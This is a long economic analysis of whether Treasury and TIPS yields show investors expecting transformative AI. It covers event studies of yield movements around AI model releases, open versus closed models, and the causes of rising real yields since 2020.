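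Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as, very crudely, an average of investors' views weighted by wealth. If investors with 1% of the wealth gave transformative AI a 50% chance within thirty years and everyone else gave it none, the price would reflect a 0.5% chance, and the thirty-year yield would rise by less than two basis points, too little to notice. If the believers held 20% of the wealth, the yield would rise by 0.35 percentage points. Believers can increase their influence by borrowing to trade, but only up to the limits just described. The best-known fund built on short AI timelines, run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly had about $1.5 billion in 2025, less than 0.01% of the $17 trillion of privately held government bonds in the earlier calculation.

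Whether it makes sense to bet on transformative AI also depends on how many investors already expect it. An early short seller profits only if more people later adopt the same view. If everyone open to the idea has already traded and the rest remain sceptical for ten years, the last to join will lose money, and anyone who foresees this will stay out. This problem would be more serious if opinions spread only by persuasion, but new AI systems keep appearing, and each one gives sceptics another reason to reconsider.

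### Whether people facing extinction would spend more

The argument that extinction risk raises interest rates assumes that people who fear extinction will save less. Some critics doubt this. They say that what people did with their savings won't matter if the world ends, so sensible people should plan for its survival.

That reasoning overlooks spending before the danger arrives, which people enjoy whether or not they survive it. Suppose a household expects to spend $60,000 a year for forty years, then learns that there is an even chance of extinction after ten. With log utility and no interest, its best plan is to spend $96,000 a year for the first ten years and $48,000 a year afterwards if it survives. This is a large change in behaviour, but the benefit is equivalent to having only 5.6% more to spend throughout, and interest on the extra borrowing would reduce it. A household that did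 nothing would lose little, and many probably would do nothing.

Pension funds have even less reason to react to extinction risk. A fund that owes pensions in 2056 holds bonds that pay in 2056, and extinction would cancel both, so its managers could be certain that the risk was high and still see no need to sell. Since such funds are among the main buyers of very long bonds, extinction risk might raise yields by less than the Ramsey rule implies, unless other investors sold instead.

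### What bond investors were considering by 2026

The claim that investors have never thought about AI is hard to defend now, though it was plausible in January 2023. Andrews and Farboodi find that long-term yields change around the release of new AI models, and Christensen and Rudebusch describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about AI's effect on interest rates.

Much of this attention concerns effects far smaller than 30% growth, and many observers expect yields to fall. The bond manager PIMCO argues in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* that AI may lower real rates over the medium term, because worried people will save more and investors will expect healthier government finances. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects long yields to drop whether AI succeeds or fails, as 董 reports in *AI成功带来通缩、AI失败转向安全！*. Success would lower prices across the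 economy, while failure might halve the Nasdaq and send investors into Treasuries. In a February 2026 University of Chicago poll cited in Robeco's *Divergent*, nearly 60% of economists thought AI's effect on the neutral real rate would be negligible.

That same month, an essay by Citrini, written as a memo from June 2028, described AI replacing office workers until consumer demand collapsed. Share prices fell after it spread, and some people blamed the essay. Halperin told the Mercatus Center interviewer that the episode showed how far ahead investors look. It could just as well show the opposite, because if a piece of fiction did move prices, investors can't have thought the scenario through beforehand.

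By 2026, investors had clearly noticed AI, but there is little sign that many bond investors had estimated the probability of explosive growth or extinction.

### The forecasting record

Nobody has a record of how well bond markets foresee technological revolutions, so both sides borrow evidence from elsewhere.

Todd's review of AI forecasts seems at first to support those who distrust the market. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. If specialists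 underestimated progress by this much, bond traders may well have done so too.

But Todd scored forecasters, researchers and company leaders, not bond prices. The errors he found also concern what AI can do and how much money AI companies earn. Most forecasters correctly expected little change by now in output and employment, which matter much more for interest rates. Bond yields that implied no boom before 2026 were also accurate.

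Other reviews are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation was well behind. Investors may have been slow to react, or the scenario's valuation may have been too high.

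Markets have performed impressively on narrower questions. After the United States tested hydrogen bombs in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that lithium was the secret ingredient. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 entrants, human and AI, in a forecasting contest that shows them the current prediction-market price. Of these, 442 did worse than that price, and none clearly beat it. Forecasting one company's product or events that will soon be settled is a very different test from pricing a thirty-year bond.

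Covid-19 is a closer comparison, because investors had to judge an unfamiliar event that would affect the whole economy. US shares began to crash on 20 February 2020. Several commenters on Chow and colleagues' post recalled preparing for a pandemic two or three weeks earlier. Others replied that the crash began just as the virus was visibly spreading in several countries outside China, and that few people had been confident before then. Even if the first commenters are right, the market was only weeks late. A similar delay with AI would leave short sellers plenty of time to profit unless the final stage were extremely fast.

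### Combining prices with direct evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how much a quiet bond market should change someone's mind. Let *a* be the chance that yields would already have risen sharply if transformative AI were less than ten years away, and *f* the chance that they would have done so even if it were not. When yields have not risen sharply,

new odds = old odds × (1 − a)/(1 − f)

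With *f* at 5%, the results are:

| Chance that the market would have reacted (*a*) | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 59% |
| 40% | 21% | 49% |
| 90% | 4% | 14% |

Most of the disagreement here is about *a*. Someone who trusts markets almost completely should nearly abandon short timelines, while someone who thinks traders have never considered transformative AI can ignore yields. A middling view might put a 60% chance on enough investors having been convinced by now, and a 70% chance on yields then having risen, rather than fallen as Maresca's model implies. Multiplying the two gives an *a* of about 40%. On that view, the bond market is a reason to lower a 30% estimate for short timelines to about 21%, which is a real reduction but doesn't rule them out.

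Direct evidence on AI progress changes the estimate in the same way. If the progress of the past two years was twice as likely with short timelines as without them, the estimate rises from 21% to 35%. That ratio may be too high, because in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test results about as well as people who expected them later. Fast progress on tests therefore does not distinguish the two views very well. If the progress was only a quarter more likely with short timelines, the estimate rises to 25%.

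The two kinds of evidence also overlap. Investors read about the same test results as everyone else, so their calm is evidence of how people with money at stake interpret AI progress, not an independent measurement of it. Halperin considers market prices from before ChatGPT the most useful, when few people were thinking about AI timelines. This seems backwards, because a price can't reflect a view that hardly anyone holds. As more investors take an interest, *a* should rise, and the absence of very high yields becomes stronger evidence against short timelines.

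Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that he is substantially more optimistic than investors about transformative AI and now spends at least half his working time on its economics. He gives market prices the most weight over short horizons, where traders have less time to go broke before a correct bet pays off, and says prices make him less worried about transformative AI arriving within a few years.

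## How bond yields move when AI models are released

Changes in bond yields over a few weeks are easier to interpret as evidence of what investors believe about AI than the level of yields, which also depends on ageing, public debt and other forces. If yields regularly move in the same direction when laboratories release new AI models, beliefs about AI are a natural explanation. Economists test for such a pattern with an event study. In the main one on AI and bonds, Andrews and Farboodi find that yields fall around releases, whereas the Ramsey rule predicts that news of faster growth would raise them.

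### Thirty release dates

Their July 2026 version covers 31 models released on 30 dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. They picked models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because these laboratories' models were most often near the top of Arena, a website that ranks AI models by having people choose between two answers. They preferred model releases to companies' earnings announcements because a new model shows how fast AI is improving and has less to do with one company's finances.

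The study followed yields on ordinary Treasuries and TIPS from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. Treasury yields fell on average, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release.

Yields move normally until 10 to 15 trading days before a release, then begin to fall. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that news leaks, since outsiders sometimes get early access. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, received OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. But a few testers seem unlikely to move the Treasury market two or three weeks ahead. Rumours might reach more investors. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that a prediction market on GPT-5's release date began to move only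 four days before the release, although information about how good the model would be had been emerging for months. If some news leaks even before the study's window opens, the study will understate the effect of releases.

### Overlapping windows and random movements

A window of 30 trading days on each side of a release contains 61 trading days. In 2025, when the four laboratories released models on sixteen dates, an average trading day fell within nearly four windows. An apparent early reaction to one model may therefore be a late reaction to the previous one.

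To deal with this, Andrews and Farboodi borrowed a regression from Björkegren, which treats each day's change in yield as a sum:

change in yield = sum of α(j) over all nearby releases + noise

Here j is the number of trading days since a release (negative before it), and α(j) is the typical change on such a day. For example, 25 February 2025 came one trading day after Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two before GPT-4.5, so the change in yield that day includes α(1) and α(−2), as well as terms for other releases that winter. The sum of α(j) over the window is the total effect of a typical release. The method fully separates overlapping releases only if they all have the same effect. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this weakness but consider an imperfect correction better than none.

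A one-day window mostly avoids the overlap. PIMCO looked only at the 43 days since January 2023 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released an important model. The five-year, five-year forward real rate fell by a total of about 100 basis points on those days, although it rose by about 100 over the whole period. If the rate typically moves by 6 basis points a day, random movements over 43 days would usually produce a net change of about 40 basis points in either direction, so a fall of 100 would be unusual. These falls are consistent with Christensen and Rudebusch's conclusion that AI news does not explain the rise in r* since 2020.

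Andrews and Farboodi use two main tests to judge whether chance could have produced their results:

- For the permutation test, they pick random trading days as fake release dates, with the same number in each calendar year as in the real data, and repeat the calculation 5,000 times. If few sets of fake dates produce a change as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that release dates are random within each year.
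- For the time-shift test, they keep the real dates and slide the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for laboratories that hurry out a model after a rival's release, but it assumes that yields behave in the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, which leaves only 22 of the 30 dates.

### Faster and slower progress

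Andrews and Farboodi separated the models that impressed people from those that disappointed using forecasts from Metaculus, where more than 1,900 people have predicted when a "general" AI system will first appear. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test (convincing a sceptical judge that it is human), have general robotic abilities and do well on several tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier in the weeks around 17 of the releases, suggesting faster progress than people had expected, and later around the other 13.

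The table shows p-values, which give the probability of a change at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. They already account for the many maturities that Andrews and Farboodi tested.

| Test and window | All releases | Faster progress | Slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, 15 days each side | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.98 |
| Permutation, 30 days each side | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.74 |
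| Time shift, 15 days each side | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.00 |
| Time shift, 30 days each side | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.00 |

Yields fall significantly only around the releases that represent faster progress. Around the other releases, ordinary Treasury yields fall slightly, and TIPS yields behave about the same as they do around random dates.

Doubling the smaller p-value corrects for the choice between the two windows. For all releases together, this gives 0.08 with the permutation test and 0.16 with the time-shift test. For the faster-progress releases, it gives 0.014 and 0.06. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence that yields fall around impressive releases, especially as Andrews and Farboodi added the split after publishing their first results.

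The table also doesn't show that the two groups differ, because an effect can be significant in one small group and not in another even when it is equally large in both. For a more direct comparison, Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved. With 15 days on each side of a release, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, so yields tended to fall most when the Metaculus date moved earlier by the most. With 30 days on each side, the correlation drops to 0.22 and is no longer significant.

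Some weakening of the correlation is normal, because a longer window lets in more unrelated news. At 6 basis points a day, random movements typically add up to about 33 basis points over 30 days and 46 over 60. That extra noise should reduce a correlation of 0.61 to about 0.43, but the actual correlation falls to 0.22. With only 30 releases, the difference between 0.43 and 0.22 could easily be chance, so the drop weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

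Yields don't rise around the slower-progress releases, though bad news about AI should presumably raise them if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases brought good news, only less of it. Forecasters on Metaculus also estimate the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040. This probability rose on average by 1.3 percentage points around the faster-progress releases and by 0.5 points around the slower ones. If yields respond in proportion, they should fall about two-fifths as much around the slower releases, which would be hard to detect with only 13 such releases. But the 2040 probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise after that, so almost all of this evidence comes from the releases of 2022 and 2023.

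### Extinction, abundance and expected growth

Yields would fall if investors came to think extinction or unlimited abundance less likely. To test whether this could fully explain the fall in yields, Andrews and Farboodi compare the prices of an ordinary Treasury bond and TIPS that mature on the same date.

Suppose investors lower the chance of extinction within ten years from 10% to 5%. Both bonds become 5.6% more valuable (0.95/0.90), because the chance that someone will be alive to collect has risen equally for both. The ratio of their prices therefore stays the same. For bonds that pay out in *h* years, that ratio is

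Treasury price / TIPS price = [(1 + Treasury yield)/(1 + TIPS yield)]^(−h)

Around releases, the ratio hardly changes for short bonds but rises for longer ones. The rise becomes marginally significant at a maturity of nine years and is clearer at longer maturities. Something besides the chance of extinction or abundance must therefore have changed, though that chance may have changed too. It was most likely long-run expected inflation, since ordinary Treasuries gain value relative to TIPS when investors expect less inflation. A change in how easily investors can sell TIPS would also move the ratio.

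Andrews and Farboodi then ask how much investors would have to change their minds to explain the fall in real yields. They use a version of the Ramsey rule in which

change in forward rate = γ × change in expected growth + change in the yearly chance of extinction or abundance

where γ measures risk aversion and equals 1/σ. Real forward rates for the years after the tenth fell by 0.098 percentage points more around releases than around an average date. With γ = 2, this implies that each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year. If expected growth did not change, the yearly chance of extinction or abundance must have fallen by 0.098 points instead. Greater uncertainty about AI's effect on growth would have lowered distant forward rates more than nearer ones, because the uncertainty compounds over time, but Andrews and Farboodi find almost no such tilt.

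These numbers are hard to believe if taken literally. Over 30 releases, they add up to a drop of 1.47 percentage points in expected growth, which would eliminate most of the 2% that investors might ordinarily expect. If investors instead lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or abundance, the total drop is 2.93 points. They must then have put that chance at 2.93% or more in late 2022, or nearly 60% over thirty years. The thirty-year real yield was only about 1.6% at the time, so it would have been about −1.3% if investors had seen no chance of either outcome.

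Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. The model assumes that everyone can insure against everything and therefore shares in the same total consumption. It also assumes that AI's effect on growth is unrelated to when extinction or abundance arrives, although more powerful AI might well bring either one sooner. The totals are probably overstated as well. This part of the analysis uses simple averages instead of the regression, so adding up 30 releases counts many days several times.

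### Shares, company bonds and default insurance

The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly behave the same way around model releases as around random dates. According to MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi noticed modest rises in the S&P 500 around releases in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia's price can easily change by 10% in a few weeks for unrelated reasons, so a moderate reaction would be hard to detect with 30 releases.

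Yields on highly rated company bonds fall along with Treasury yields around the faster-progress releases. The spread between the two narrows slightly, though not significantly. It widens significantly around the slower-progress releases, which suggests that investors became more worried about some companies' ability to repay. This fits poorly with the idea that these releases were merely less good news. One possible explanation is that they were bad news for companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centres and good or neutral news for everyone else.

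The only significant movements in the price of insurance against a US government default come early in the window around the faster-progress releases, before most of the fall in yields. The dollar falls a little, but the fall is mostly not significant, and Treasury trading volume is not unusual.

### How the results changed between versions

A year earlier, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) had concluded that new models led investors to expect less growth, less risk of extinction, or both. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had thought the study might show growth expectations rising, and he called the fall in yields "very, very surprising".

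In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi based their main results on 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, included DeepSeek, and used medians instead of averages. In the window of 15 days on each side of a release, the fall in yields was significant for thirty-year Treasuries (p = 0.04) but not for ten-year ones (p = 0.15). The fall was stronger in 2023 than in 2024. With γ = 2, the implied drop in expected growth was 0.104 points per release, about twice the later estimate.

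In that version, yields moved by ordinary amounts around releases but fell unusually often. This is also surprising, because if AI news matters to bond investors, yields should move more than usual around releases, rising for some models and falling for others. A steady run of moderately good news could produce the observed pattern, as could an unrelated factor that happened to lower yields around many of the same dates.

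The 2026 version no longer treats lower growth expectations as the main interpretation and gives more attention to theories in which good AI news lowers yields. Andrews and Farboodi ended the 2025 version's main sample before that year's tariff announcements and other policy changes, whereas 16 of the 30 dates in the 2026 version's sample fall in 2025.

They also changed the dates of some models:

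| Model | Date in the 2025 version | Date in the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 1.5 | 28 March 2024 | 15 May 2024 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 5 December 2024 | 12 September 2024 (preview) |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 | 11 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 (Flash version) |

Each choice is defensible, because laboratories often release a model in stages. But each of the three changes shifts the window, 15 days on either side of the release date, to entirely different days. That leaves a lot of room for judgement in a study with 30 dates.

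Andrews and Farboodi's faster-progress result for the newer dates keeps its direction when they drop any one, two or three dates, though it loses statistical significance for some combinations of two or three. One of the dates is 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which might have distorted the result. The result for long-term bonds also holds when they control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. It remains significant when they draw the fake dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic data releases or Treasury auctions. This makes it less likely that the result arises only because AI laboratories tend to release models at the same time as other news that lowers yields.

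### Open and closed models

All the models in the main 2026 sample come from laboratories that keep their flagship models closed, so customers can use them but not download them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. Björkegren compared 24 closed models with 23 open ones, all released between November 2022 and August 2025. The open models came from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, though the last two mostly release closed models.

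The table gives the average change in yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it.

| Bond | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year Treasury | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| 30-year Treasury | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |
| 10-year TIPS | −12.4 | +6.5 | 18.9 |
| 30-year TIPS | −9.6 | +6.8 | 16.4 |

Yields fall around releases of closed models, as Andrews and Farboodi found, but rise around releases of open ones. The combined effect is close to zero. This makes the large totals from the earlier studies less puzzling, since the falls and rises would roughly cancel out. But the difference between open and closed releases also makes it harder to believe that investors are reacting to AI progress itself, because both kinds of model use similar technology.

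Open models tend to be less capable, and many come from China, so something other than their openness might explain the difference. Björkegren found no clear difference between more and less capable models, between those close to the best of their time and those further behind, or between Chinese and other open models. He also found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. That casts some doubt on the split in the 2026 version, although he used different dates and included open models.

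The rise in yields around open releases is the less certain half of his finding. Its p-value is 0.07 for ten-year Treasuries and 0.06 for thirty-year Treasuries, and it is not significant for TIPS. In several of his checks, the rise is also hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. The evidence for a difference between open and closed releases is stronger.

Many of the releases also come close together. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Meta's open Llama 3.3 appeared one day after the full version of o1. Investors can hardly have pushed yields up for one model and down for the other over almost the same six weeks. The regression's estimate of the difference between open and closed models has to come from releases that are further apart, which are only some of the 47.

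When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 open releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the faster-progress releases, though less significantly. They split the larger sample by the Metaculus forecast rather than by openness, so the result does not directly contradict Björkegren's finding.

### What the rival explanations predict

Several theories can account for falling yields, but they make different predictions about other prices.

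| Explanation | What good AI news should do | What happens around releases |
|---|---|---|
| People expect to be richer, or firms want to invest more | Raise real yields | Real yields fall |
| Extinction or abundance becomes less likely | Raise Treasury and TIPS prices in the same proportion | Long-term Treasuries gain more |
| Workers who cannot buy shares save more (Maresca) | Lower yields slightly | The falls look large when added up |
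| Wealthy owners save more as AI makes them richer (Caballero) | Raise share prices and lower yields | Yields fall, but shares show no clear rise |
| Faster growth makes US government debt safer (Kung and colleagues) | Lower ordinary Treasury yields more than TIPS and company-bond yields | Broadly fits closed models but not open ones |

The fiscal explanation makes the most precise predictions. In the example by Kung and colleagues in which ordinary Treasury yields fall by 101 basis points, TIPS yields should fall by at most 61, or 60% as much. In Björkegren's data, the ratio around closed releases is 64% for ten-year bonds and 55% for thirty-year bonds. Lower inflation and a lower term premium would presumably reduce company bond yields too, but the higher convenience yield would not, so company bond yields should fall by about 83% as much as Treasury yields. Björkegren finds that yields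 on company bonds of 15 years or more fall by 14.6 basis points, 83% of the fall in thirty-year Treasury yields. The data are too noisy for this close match to count for much, and an equal fall in both yields would fit them almost as well.

Using a model from Federal Reserve staff, PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a lower term premium, which is close to the 44 out of 101 basis points in the fiscal example. The other half must come mainly from lower expected short-term interest rates. This still fits the fiscal explanation if investors expect lower inflation, but it better fits the theories about saving if they expect lower *real* rates. PIMCO does not separate the two, and its estimate of the term premium's share depends on the model's assumption about how quickly interest rates return to normal.

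The main problem for the fiscal explanation is open models, which should also raise productivity and tax revenue, and so lower Treasury yields around their release. Theories about who gains from AI better explain the difference between open and closed models. Closed models may concentrate profits in a few companies, while open ones may spread the gains to people who would otherwise save out of fear. Björkegren also suggests that open models let more kinds of firms invest in AI, which would increase borrowing and push yields up. He has no direct evidence for either idea.

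None of these theories explains why yields fall around releases of impressive closed models but do not rise around releases of disappointing ones. Models released in 2026 would provide a useful test, because they did not influence the choice to split models by forecasts or by openness.

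## Why real yields have risen since 2020

The US ten-year real yield has risen by about four percentage points since 2021. Yields tend to fall when AI laboratories release closed models, so most of the rise must have come on other days. Much of it came before most investors had heard of ChatGPT.

### From −1% to almost 3%

The table gives monthly averages, except in the last row. The figures come from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025) in FRED, an online database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The exceptions are the ten-year figure for May 2026, which comes from ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), and the December figures, which come from the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026).

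| Date | 10-year TIPS | 30-year TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 0.04% | 0.43% |
| August 2020 | −1.01% | −0.35% |
| November 2021 | −1.06% | −0.44% |
| November 2022 | 1.52% | 1.60% |
| October 2023 | 2.41% | 2.48% |
| September 2024 | 1.62% | 1.93% |
| May 2026 | 2.04% | 2.73% |
| 2 December 2026 | 2.91% | 3.28% |

Most of the increase in ten-year and thirty-year real yields came in the two years to October 2023. Both yields had fallen by September 2024. By May 2026 the thirty-year yield had passed its October 2023 level, while the ten-year yield had only partly recovered. Both rose further that summer. The thirty-year yield reached 3.03% on 31 July and fell below 3% in early August. On 20 August the Treasury sold thirty-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at such an auction in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*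 (2026). The same bond had yielded 2.473% in February, and the half-point rise cut its price by about a tenth, before adjusting for inflation.

The ten-year Treasury yield also rose, from 3.97% in late February to 4.77% on 1 September. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that most of the increase since February was in real yields. Tipswatch mainly blames the inflation shock from the war in Iran, along with heavier borrowing by governments and companies. An inflation shock can raise real yields if investors expect the Federal Reserve to respond by raising interest rates. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that in August investors were expecting rate rises, while their inflation expectations had stayed broadly steady.

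Robertson adds that British and German ten-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade that month. The British yield was still slightly negative at the end of 2022. A fund manager quoted in the article thought that in Europe, defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more than AI spending. The rise in several countries at once is hard to attribute to the US Congress alone. It is weaker evidence against AI as a cause, because investors who expected AI to transform the world economy would want higher returns on German bonds too.

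Real yields can also jump within days. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) gives a ten-year real yield of 2.63% on 6 November and 2.91% a week later. That increase is about a third as large as the rise between May and December.

### Comparison with short AI timelines

ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022. By then, the ten-year yield had made 65% of its rise from November 2021 to December 2026, and the thirty-year yield had made 55%. Few investors were probably thinking about transformative AI before then, when central banks were raising interest rates to fight inflation.

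Since November 2022 the thirty-year yield has risen by another 1.68 points. If investors had ignored transformative AI until then and nothing else had affected yields since, the earlier formula, −ln(1 − *p*)/30, would imply that they now gave it a 40% chance within thirty years. The ten-year yield rose by 1.39 points, which would imply a 13% chance within ten years. Even on these generous assumptions, investors would have fairly long timelines, since an even chance of transformative AI within ten years would have added almost seven points to the ten-year yield. Their timelines could be shorter only if something else had pushed yields down by several points over the same period.

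The rise since May 2026 looks a little more like what we would see if investors expected transformative AI soon. The ten-year yield rose by 0.87 percentage points and the thirty-year yield by only 0.55, so the implied rate for years 10 to 30 rose by about 0.4. Investors therefore changed their minds mostly about the next ten years. But expected rate rises by the Federal Reserve, or a few years of heavy borrowing to build data centres, would also raise the nearer rates most. If beliefs about AI explained the whole 0.87-point rise, investors would be assigning an extra 8% chance to transformative AI within ten years.

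Ordinary optimism about growth could explain the increase just as well. *What higher interest rates are telling us* (Brown and Irwin, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed higher yields largely to better US growth prospects. In *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, Klein (2026) points out that US incomes and spending were growing by about 7% a year in dollar terms, and argues that yields were still low for an economy growing that fast. The economist Nouriel Roubini also credits higher potential growth and investment, and in *where will the global bond rout hit growth and equities* he considers the possibility that new technologies raise US potential growth from 2% to 3% or more. Based on the slope in the survey data, one extra percentage point of growth would raise the real rate by half a point; under log utility, it would raise the rate by a full point. That would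 explain a good part of the increase since 2022 without anyone expecting growth of 30%.

### Adding up three-day windows

To find out which news raised r*, Christensen and Rudebusch applied a method from the economist Sebastian Hillenbrand to the four daily estimates described earlier. For each kind of event, they added up the changes in r* on the day before, the day of and the day after every event. If fiscal news caused the rise in r*, for instance, the total for fiscal events should be close to the whole rise.

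Christensen and Rudebusch applied this to 52 fiscal events, 26 AI release dates and the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. The AI dates follow Andrews and Farboodi's list, except that Christensen and Rudebusch moved Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash back to 11 December 2024, the date in Google's changelog. The table shows changes in r* from each estimate's low point, in 2020 or 2021, to 30 September 2025.

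| Days counted | Range across the four estimates, basis points | Average, basis points |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +96 to +147 | +116 |
| Around fiscal news | +17 to +34 | +23 |
| Around AI releases | −23 to −35 | −28 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −6 to −39 | −23 |

Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and AI and monetary news account for none of it. If we ignore a few overlapping windows, r* must have risen by about 1.4 percentage points over all the remaining days combined, which is more than the total increase.

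The estimate that fiscal news explains a fifth of the rise in r* is probably too high. Christensen and Rudebusch deliberately included a broad set of events, even cost estimates for bills that never became law, and the effect is not statistically significant. Fiscal news may have mattered more for ordinary bond yields than for r*. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by 65 basis points around the same events, out of a total rise of roughly 220 since January 2020, although that result isn't significant either. The difference fits the finding by Bhatt and colleagues that debt raises the term premium more than r*.

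The declines in r* around AI releases are spread fairly evenly over the dates. Three of the four estimates are statistically significant at the 10% level, but only one is at the 5% level. The five-year, five-year forward TIPS yield fell by about 63 basis points in the same windows, so lower r* explains between a third and just over half of that fall. The rest would be lower term or liquidity premiums. These windows are much shorter than those in the other release studies, so unrelated news is less of a problem.

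### What could have happened on the other days

The result is strong evidence that investors' immediate reactions to new models did not add up to a large rise in r* between late 2022 and September 2025. The published t-statistics imply a standard error of 13 to 20 basis points for each total. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, AI releases would have raised r* by only about 5 basis points.

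But the AI windows cover 75 trading days, about a tenth of those between ChatGPT's launch and the end of the sample. Suppose investors gradually became more optimistic about AI as they used it at work, listened to earnings calls and watched customers adopt it. If that optimism raised r* by 50 basis points at a steady pace, only about 5 basis points of the rise would fall inside the windows, too few to detect. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge this possibility. Their test also misses any reaction that comes more than a day before or after a release.

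Investors might instead wait for the Federal Reserve to interpret the news. Hillenbrand found that almost all of the long decline in US yields before the pandemic happened within three days of Federal Reserve meetings, and Christensen and Rudebusch show that the same was true of r*. If investors still waited for the Federal Reserve, the effects of AI and public debt should appear around those meetings. But since 2020, r* has fallen around meetings while rising overall, so this doesn't explain the recent rise.

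The absence of AI events before November 2022 seems less of a problem. Google announced its LaMDA language model in May 2021 and published a paper on a larger one, PaLM, in April 2022. But the public couldn't use either at the time, and Americans rarely searched for "artificial intelligence" until ChatGPT came out. A few specialists may have foreseen what was coming, but they would have needed a lot of money to move the Treasury market.

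The sample's end date matters more, because it excludes the entire 2026 rise in real yields. By then AI companies were borrowing much more.

For the earlier rise, Christensen and Rudebusch suggest looking for global causes, since r* appears to have risen in many countries. Asian exporters and oil producers may be buying fewer Western assets as trade and finance fragment. Investors may also want more compensation for inflation after the surge that followed the pandemic, and the move to low-carbon energy requires a lot of investment. These are possible explanations, not findings. A declining convenience yield looks less promising, because Del Negro, Elbarmi and Pham, whom Christensen and Rudebusch cite, find that changes in the perceived safety and liquidity of government bonds account for little of the recent rise in r*.

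### Borrowing to build data centres

AI can raise real interest rates in two ways that commentators often conflate. People who expect AI to make them richer may save less, which is the effect in the Ramsey rule. Companies also need money now to build data centres, which raises the demand for savings whether or not AI ever produces much growth. A rise in yields from the second cause mostly reflects what a few companies and their lenders expect to earn in the next several years.

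Robertson reports that large technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta issued almost $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Investors and analysts told him that this borrowing was a leading reason for the rise in yields, in addition to a US government deficit of about $1.9 trillion.

The amounts borrowed look too small to explain the rise in real yields unless investors expect much more borrowing to come. The $220 billion in company bonds is about 0.7% of US GDP. If company bonds affect yields as much as government debt does, at 2 to 4 basis points for each percentage point of GDP, they would add only 1 to 3 basis points.

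Bond sales understate the demand for savings, though, because companies also spend cash that they could have lent or paid to shareholders. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article, puts capital spending by the five largest data-centre investors at $200 billion in 2024 and close to $1 trillion by 2027. The extra $800 billion is about 2.5% of GDP, which by the same rule would add 5 to 10 basis points to yields for each year that spending stayed so high. Investors who expected five such years might demand yields 25 to 50 basis points higher today. That would be a sizeable part of the rise since May, but a small part of the rise since 2021.

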